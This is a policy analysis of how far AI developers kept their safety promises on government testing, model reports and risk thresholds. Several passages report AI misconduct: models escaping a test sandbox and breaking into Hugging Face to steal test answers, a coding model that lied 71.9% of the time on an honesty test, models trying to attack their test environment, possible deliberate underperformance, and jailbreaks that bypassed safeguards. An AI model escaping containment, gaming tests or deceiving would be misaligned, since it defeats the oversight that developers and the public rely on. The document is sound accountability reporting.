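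It was less clear whether the three companies had broken a promise. One reader of the newsletter suspected that Politico had imagined the commitment. Another thought the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and violated its spirit, since they did not deny making one when they replied to Politico. A third suspected that the agreement was only the chair's statement, in which case there was nothing specific to violate. The newsletter then revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

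Under the published text, withholding access was not a breach, because the companies had never promised it. If they privately agreed to what Sunak described, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta fell short. But nobody has published the terms of such an agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies broke one. The companies have not denied agreeing, which is some evidence that they did, but it does not establish which models they would have had to share, or when.

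In spring 2024 a British minister gave the House of Commons a more favourable account, saying that the institute "is testing both pre and post deployment", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary debates. That was literally true if Google DeepMind had provided access, but it could easily have led MPs to think that the other leading developers had too.

### What the later agreements gave testers

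The first clear agreements on access came in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. The companies would give the institute access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The evidence for a similar promise at Bletchley was a politician's speech rather than a document the companies had signed.

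The Trump administration later renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and kept the testing voluntary. Many of the other leading developers began offering models to CAISI in the spring of 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The think tank thought developers could agree to share models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release, without a new law.

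What a government can learn from early access depends on what the developer provides. Testers using an ordinary chat interface see roughly what a customer would. If the model refuses a dangerous request, they may not learn whether it could have done what they asked. Developers can therefore offer a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. With access to the weights, testers could also retrain the model and run it on their own computers, but a leak would let others copy it.

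When the British institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave it helpful-only versions, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The testers could also read the reasoning of the safety monitor, which checks for misuse, and see real-time signals from the classifiers that flag dangerous content. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and its classifier training. With only the finished chatbot, the testers would have found it much harder to see why a safeguard failed.

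The access was sometimes short. The British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Such brief access makes it hard to argue that government testing has to delay a release by months. It also means that a developer can give a government only a few days with a model and still truthfully say that the government tested it before release.

Access also varied by model. British MPs complained in 2025 about Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro (see the next section). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in 2026 the British institute received Anthropic's first Mythos model at its launch in April and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

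### How the United States turned a favour into a near-condition

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order on access to powerful models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

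The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for these models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the 30 days would come before the release to trusted partners, not to the public. The US government would therefore see a model first, and a foreign institute might get access only later.

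The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have imposed such a system without statutory authority. The order also sets no minimum period of access and does not require developers to provide model weights or a version without safeguards. On paper, then, a developer could decline to take part.

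Events over the next few weeks made declining look riskier. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and the related Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because the government had not based it on a formal test or an agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed doubt that export-control law fitted the case.

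To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro. The settlement let the company put its models back on the market.

OpenAI faced the same pressure at an earlier stage of its next release. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it limited the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release.

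Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these steps amount to licensing and that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the strongest evidence comes from OpenAI and Altman. Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests is harder to establish. A security flaw reportedly triggered the export controls, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused to let the government test its models. The episode did show that the government could take a model off the market at short notice, which gave other developers a reason to agree to its requests.

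In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from both left and right signed a letter asking for its release. Without the text, outsiders cannot check which models the framework covers or what a developer agrees to by taking part. Participation is still legally voluntary, and no statute generally requires US government testing before release, but a company with a powerful new model now has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

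### How Britain lost its early access

The British institute was affected that autumn, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute access first. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did have access. ITPro described this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, but Anthropic had also released Claude 3 in 2024 without the institute testing it first.

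On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the developers were "American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models.

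The official's explanation makes it less clear who was responsible for withholding Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said at launch that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible, which suggests the decision was not entirely its own. But the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release around the same time. Either the Americans had already finished with Astra, or they did not apply their policy as consistently as the official claimed.

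The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. If the British testers had not received the models by the launch, they could no longer test them before release.

Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, as it had for an earlier model. This was a real loss for the institute, but it did not breach the Bletchley statement, which never required Anthropic to provide a model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 late in that model's life, but the talks are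 not evidence that Anthropic missed an agreed date.

The Trump administration reversed its request in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the reversal. However, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing 40 days before the reversal.

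The reversal allows developers to share their models with Britain but does not require them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute still has no legal power to compel access, and that giving it that power would take legislation. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

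## Safety frameworks and model reports published late or never

When a government cannot make a company hand over a model, the public mostly has to rely on what the company publishes. Developers promised to publish safety frameworks by a set date, but they mostly set no deadline for the reports they promised on individual models. As a result, many disputes about late reports are about when a model counts as released.

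### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due on 10 February 2025, according to The Midas Project (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight.

| Status, December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
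| Related document only (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Between six and eleven of the twelve were on time. xAI did not make the deadline because it had only a draft by then. The Midas Project graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline and found that six had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The true number is probably closer to eleven, because the group also graded what the documents contained. Its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

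The six signatories without a framework are in breach because they promised to publish one by a set date and did not. Even a small developer that considers its models too weak to need a framework could have written one, since METR has drafted an example for "pre-frontier" companies. IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices are both shortfalls, because the signatories promised frameworks focused on severe risks.

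Some published frameworks also fell short of the Seoul commitments, which require each framework to set thresholds. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but none in those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

### xAI's six-month delay

xAI published a document on the day of the deadline, but it was marked as a draft. In it, xAI (2025) said that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development". On the due date, then, xAI had no framework for any model it was already offering or building. Gallagher describes the draft as consisting largely of placeholders.

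The company also said it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that xAI had missed that deadline. The full framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after the one xAI had set itself. xAI does not appear to have explained either delay.

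The Seoul delay is a shortfall because xAI had committed to publishing a framework and at first published only part of one. Missing the May date is less serious because xAI had only stated a plan, but it chose that date itself, knowing how much work remained.

The August document had more substance, including a limit on how often a model may lie (see the next section). But xAI promised little about reporting. It said it "may publish" several types of information, and may redact what it publishes. It also said it would share benchmark results on major new releases with "relevant audiences", which need not include the public. A newer framework from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

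### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it reports safety tests. It had made at least three relevant promises. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) notes that the White House commitments of 2023 required a report on each significant release within scope. In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct that called on developers to "publicly report" their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. It made similar promises in Seoul.

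The White House commitments are ambiguous about which models they cover, but that does little to excuse Google, because it was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay by saying the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google would release the model in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it, then publish a card at the full launch. Days earlier, however, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

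The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that described specific evaluations, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. A longer technical report followed in late June.

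Google fell short here, because none of the three promises exempts experimental models, and it is hard to see why a model open to anyone would not count as publicly released. The card was on time only by Google's definition of a release. Google published it the day it launched the "Preview" version, which PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes as essentially the same model. If a company can decide what counts as a release, it can also decide when its report is due. According to Doshi, Google had already run the tests it was waiting to report.

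### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported. It asked Google to:

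- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a set timetable
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say when they did so.

The last request concerned a separate promise made in Seoul, where companies had agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help assess their models' risks. Google's first model card did not mention outside testers. The April update mentioned them without naming any, and Google had not answered Fortune's direct questions about the British and American institutes.

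Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the British institute. But it said that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March. Google also named three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The magazine thus received most of the information about testers requested in the letter, 157 days after the model's release.

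PauseAI argues that the late model card violated only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, which is fair because Google says it did assess them. PauseAI considers Google's silence about testers an explicit violation. That reading is plausible but disputed, because the Seoul text does not clearly require a separate explanation for every model, and Google could say that a general account of its process is enough.

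Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, said the group had also seen apparent violations elsewhere. It focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### OpenAI's deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to Pro subscribers only on 2 February 2025. The next day, in a note added to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said the model had passed its safety reviews with a rating of medium risk. It said it would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", which it expected to do in about a month.

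OpenAI published its *Deep research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, 23 days after deep research launched. OpenAI said it had used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing. By that measure, it kept the promise in its note. It had extended access on 5 February, but only to Pro users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

This is a better defence than Google's because the first group of users was smaller and OpenAI said in advance when it would publish the card. But its White House commitment was to report on significant public releases, with no exception for those limited to expensive subscriptions. Outsiders also had good reason to want the details at launch because, as METR notes, OpenAI found that versions of the model without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

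OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said on 15 April that it was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). That same day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing safety findings "with each frontier model release".

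Whether OpenAI kept that promise depends on what "frontier" means. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* calls GPT‑4.1 "a leading model for coding". The model solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, compared with 49.3% for o3-mini and 38% for GPT‑4.5. OpenAI had published reports for both of those earlier models. But on graduate-level science questions, GPT‑4.1 scored 66.3% and o3-mini scored 77.2%. McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT‑4.1 to ChatGPT* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later argued that GPT‑4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence or introduce new ways of interacting with a model.

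Heidecke's argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks, since a weaker model is unlikely to create a danger that a stronger one doesn't, but it is less convincing for ordinary misuse. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that sells adversarial testing, found in its own tests that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI launched a public page of safety test results when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Whether the missing card breached OpenAI's promise is disputed, because the promise covered frontier models and OpenAI had not defined that term.

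### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no report at all, although it had signed the Seoul text. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a system card existed or was coming and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless".

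Soon after Grok 4's launch, users found that the model sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and changed the model's instructions. It had published no model report at launch, so outsiders could not tell whether it had known about the behaviour, though a report might not have mentioned it.

xAI published its first model card together with the August framework, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. If this was Grok 4's card and it appeared on the framework's date, it came at least 34 days after the release. Yet TIME was still reporting on 29 August that Grok 4 had no safety report, so TIME may have missed the card or xAI may have posted it later. Either way, xAI fell short of its Seoul promise and gave no reason.

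### Google again in 2026

The clearest case of 2026 also involves Google. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

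Asked about this, Google told Gallagher's organisation that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had the new model for seven days while Google referred them to a report on its predecessor. Outsiders cannot check which model was running, and even if Gallagher is right, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the new model.

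| Document | Promise | Due | Published | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI framework | A framework "focused on severe risks" | 10 February 2025 | 20 August 2025 (191 days late) | None found |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card | "Publicly report" capabilities and limitations | Release, 25 March 2025 | 16 April (22 days); fuller version 28 April (34 days) | "Experimental" release |
| Deep research card | A card "when we widen access to Plus users" | Wider release; launch was 2 February 2025 | 25 February (23 days after launch) | More testing before wider release |
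| GPT-4.1 card | Findings "with each frontier model release" | Release, 14 April 2025, if a frontier model | Never | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 card | "Publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments | Release, July 2025 | Probably late August (at least 34 days) | None given |
| Deep Think update | New evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | No publication date; update was 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro card a week later | Ran on Gemini 3 Pro |

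Neither promise specifies a publication date, so the due dates for the Gemini and Grok model cards are based on the assumption that a report should be published when the model is released.

### Why a late report fails even if it is complete

A safety report is most useful while the release can still be reconsidered. The White House text implies this by asking for the results of tests of "the model's fitness for deployment". Three weeks after a launch, millions of people may be using the model and businesses may have built products on it. A thorough report can then show them what risk they have been taking, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to take it.

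Requiring the report on launch day also gives managers a reason to delay the launch over an awkward result, because they know outsiders will read it at once. They lose that reason if the report can come later, and withdrawing a popular model is much harder than delaying one.

Late reports are still useful because researchers can compare them with reports on other models and critics can hold the company to its stated results. A company may also learn things from a small first release that it could not learn from its own tests, as OpenAI suggested with deep research. But it could publish what it knows on the first day and add the rest later. Google expanded its Gemini card twelve days after first publishing it, so it evidently did not need a final report before publishing.

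## Risk thresholds reached and safeguards in dispute

Developers promised to publish safety reports. They also promised that if tests showed a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, they would apply the safeguards in their frameworks or, at the highest levels, stop work. For a long time this second promise required little of them. In April 2025 OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later it had a model that met its highest threshold for hacking.

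### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

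OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a risk threshold. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence and decides whether the model has reached it. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections they plan and how well these work, and the group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure.

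Problems can start as early as testing. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's full ability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model may also underperform on purpose, and a developer may decide that an old test still applies and a new one isn't needed.

Classification leaves a lot to judgement, since people can disagree about how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as "hardened". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". A numerical threshold makes it easier to tell whether a model has crossed it, but a company can still argue that the threshold does not apply.

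Even when everyone accepts a model's classification, the company may misread the safeguard it promised or build a weak one. In the worst case, a model reaches a threshold before anyone has worked out what the safeguard should be.

### An old test for a new Deep Think

Google's February 2026 update of Gemini 3 Deep Think also raised the question of when a developer has to test again. The updated model scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. Google first relied on its evaluations of the older model, then told Gallagher's organisation that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

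ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, so a high score does not show that a model is better at making weapons or breaking into computers. But Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase, and this one seems clearly material.

Google's first answer would be weak even if Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, because a model can often do more when it has longer to reason. OpenAI tells its testers to use "the highest-capability tier of system settings" for this reason. The cybersecurity part of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* examined how much the model could reduce the cost of a serious attack. A mode that is much better at hard problems might reduce it further, and results from the ordinary mode would not show by how much.

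If the additional evaluations included the tests in Google's framework, Google kept its promise to test. Outsiders cannot check this because the statement Gallagher quotes does not name the tests or give any results.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 revision, added "Tracked Capability Levels", which require an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. The change may help Google detect large jumps in capability earlier, but it does not settle what Google's commitments required in February.

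### xAI's limit on lying

xAI used a number. Under its framework of August 2025, as Gallagher describes it, xAI cannot deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which had a score of 71.9%.

xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent. This seems right for a coding tool, which can change files on its user's computer and then has to give an honest account of what it changed.

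xAI had just written the limit and could have made an exception for coding models. Gallagher's account mentions no such exception, and xAI reportedly disputed the scope of the limit, not the score. Going by that account, the release was a breach. This is also the simplest of the three disputes, because the score of 71.9 can be compared directly with the limit of 50, without interpreting words like "hardened".

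xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That was just within the limit, but a model can evidently meet xAI's standard and still lie in almost half of the tests.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable coding model at the time, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity.

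The model had reached the preset scores on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. These results did not prove that the model had reached the High threshold, and Irregular, an outside security lab, found that it could not solve any of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

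Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop the model from acting against OpenAI's wishes while staff use it. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time. It acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report".

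OpenAI argued that it did not need to meet that standard. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

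Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and therefore California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording of OpenAI's framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". It based this on proxy evaluations and its own experts' judgement.

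OpenAI's framework gives this reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in its description of the risk that a model skilled at hacking, with long-range autonomy, could get past the company's own controls. The table's next column lists the safeguards under a heading that includes the term "risk-specific". One could argue that such a safeguard isn't needed where the risk is absent.

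However, the requirement has no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. This suggests OpenAI was supposed to write the Safeguards Report and argue in it that the model lacked autonomy, rather than skip the report for that reason.

The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy was also weak, and OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. US government testers at CAISI saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This doesn't show that it could carry out an attack alone, but it is a reason to be less confident than OpenAI was that the model lacked autonomy.

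OpenAI also used two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not seen evidence of it. If it had applied the first standard to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

This reading is disputed, and the critics have the better argument. If they are right, the release was a breach, because OpenAI conceded that its monitoring did not meet the standard. OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the launch documents, which was better than saying nothing but came too late to change its obligations for that launch.

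OpenAI agreed that misuse safeguards were necessary, but in 1,375 hours of attempts, red-teamers found six ways to fully bypass the system meant to block dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI replied that it had other layers of protection and judged the remaining risk small enough. It may have been right, but OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its framework sets no limit on how many such failures are acceptable.

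### The pledge to halt at Critical

OpenAI's commitments for a Critical model cover development as well as release. Its framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and had not specified such standards. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

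Under the pledge, OpenAI must halt some work if it reaches Critical without having specified a standard. It can resume once it has specified one, but it both writes the standard and decides whether it is good enough. It is unclear whether "further development" means work on the Critical model alone or on its successors too.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

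OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full cyber risk. OpenAI's framework calls for this kind of test, but the developer has to rely on containment and monitoring during the test.

Several experts thought the incident showed that a model had reached the Critical level. Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model "looks awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that "a plain reading" of the threshold would put it there, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and used several previously unknown flaws. But Johnston also saw room for doubt, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the models had used any of the most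 severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. A successful attack on one company also does not prove that a model could do the same to "many" hardened systems.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model was Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, at least for later models. A model had now got past the controls meant to contain it, which is the risk that OpenAI's framework describes. Johnston argued that a model able to break into Hugging Face plainly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the required safeguards were. OpenAI could say that the framework requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale use by staff, not for a test. But a month later it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every use of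 its models with tools.

### A partial pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and more monitoring, and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, though the framework's word is "halt".

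OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a fuller account. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI said the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and that the security work had caused "great cost and delays".

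The two-week pause in AI training was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It was not a general halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither is stopping." Anthropic had dropped its own pause pledge that February.

It is uncertain whether the two-week pause had much to do with the Critical pledge. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked it to a model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 1 September it wrote that the pause had come after that incident and was meant to harden its training systems. None of these accounts gives the dates of the pause. If it began in July, much of it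 came before OpenAI had said anything about Astra being Critical.

### The Critical designation

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user's account. These results largely answer Johnston's question about severity for Astra, but not for the models in the July incident.

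OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then built a test based on the July incident, in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

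These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model also fails to refuse more than one request in twelve, which other safeguards would have to block. OpenAI dealt with part of this risk by restricting access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

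On 28 August, four days before the designation, OpenAI resumed its largest training run, which it had paused, to develop future versions of Astra. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place.

### When the duty to halt arose

There are three plausible dates for the start of OpenAI's duty, and whether it kept its promise depends on which one is right.

| Duty begins | Reason | What OpenAI halted | Finding |
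|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | A model may have reached Critical during the Hugging Face incident | Some use of models in research, later restored with limits; possibly some training | Uncheckable |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Work on Astra that did not meet the new controls; its largest training run | Shortfall, unless the new controls were already a Critical standard |
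| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designated Astra as Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Probably kept |

The case for July is that the framework applies when a model "reaches" the threshold, whether or not OpenAI has announced it. But outsiders would need to know how capable the unreleased model was, and OpenAI did not rate it in its August or September statements. By calling Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, OpenAI implied that it had not designated the unreleased model as Critical, but it did not explain why.

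The case for 7 August is the strongest because it follows OpenAI's own practice. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and applied most of the matching safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. There is no good reason to demand more certainty at a more dangerous level. OpenAI's framework also calls for additional safeguards on models that the company forecasts will reach Critical.

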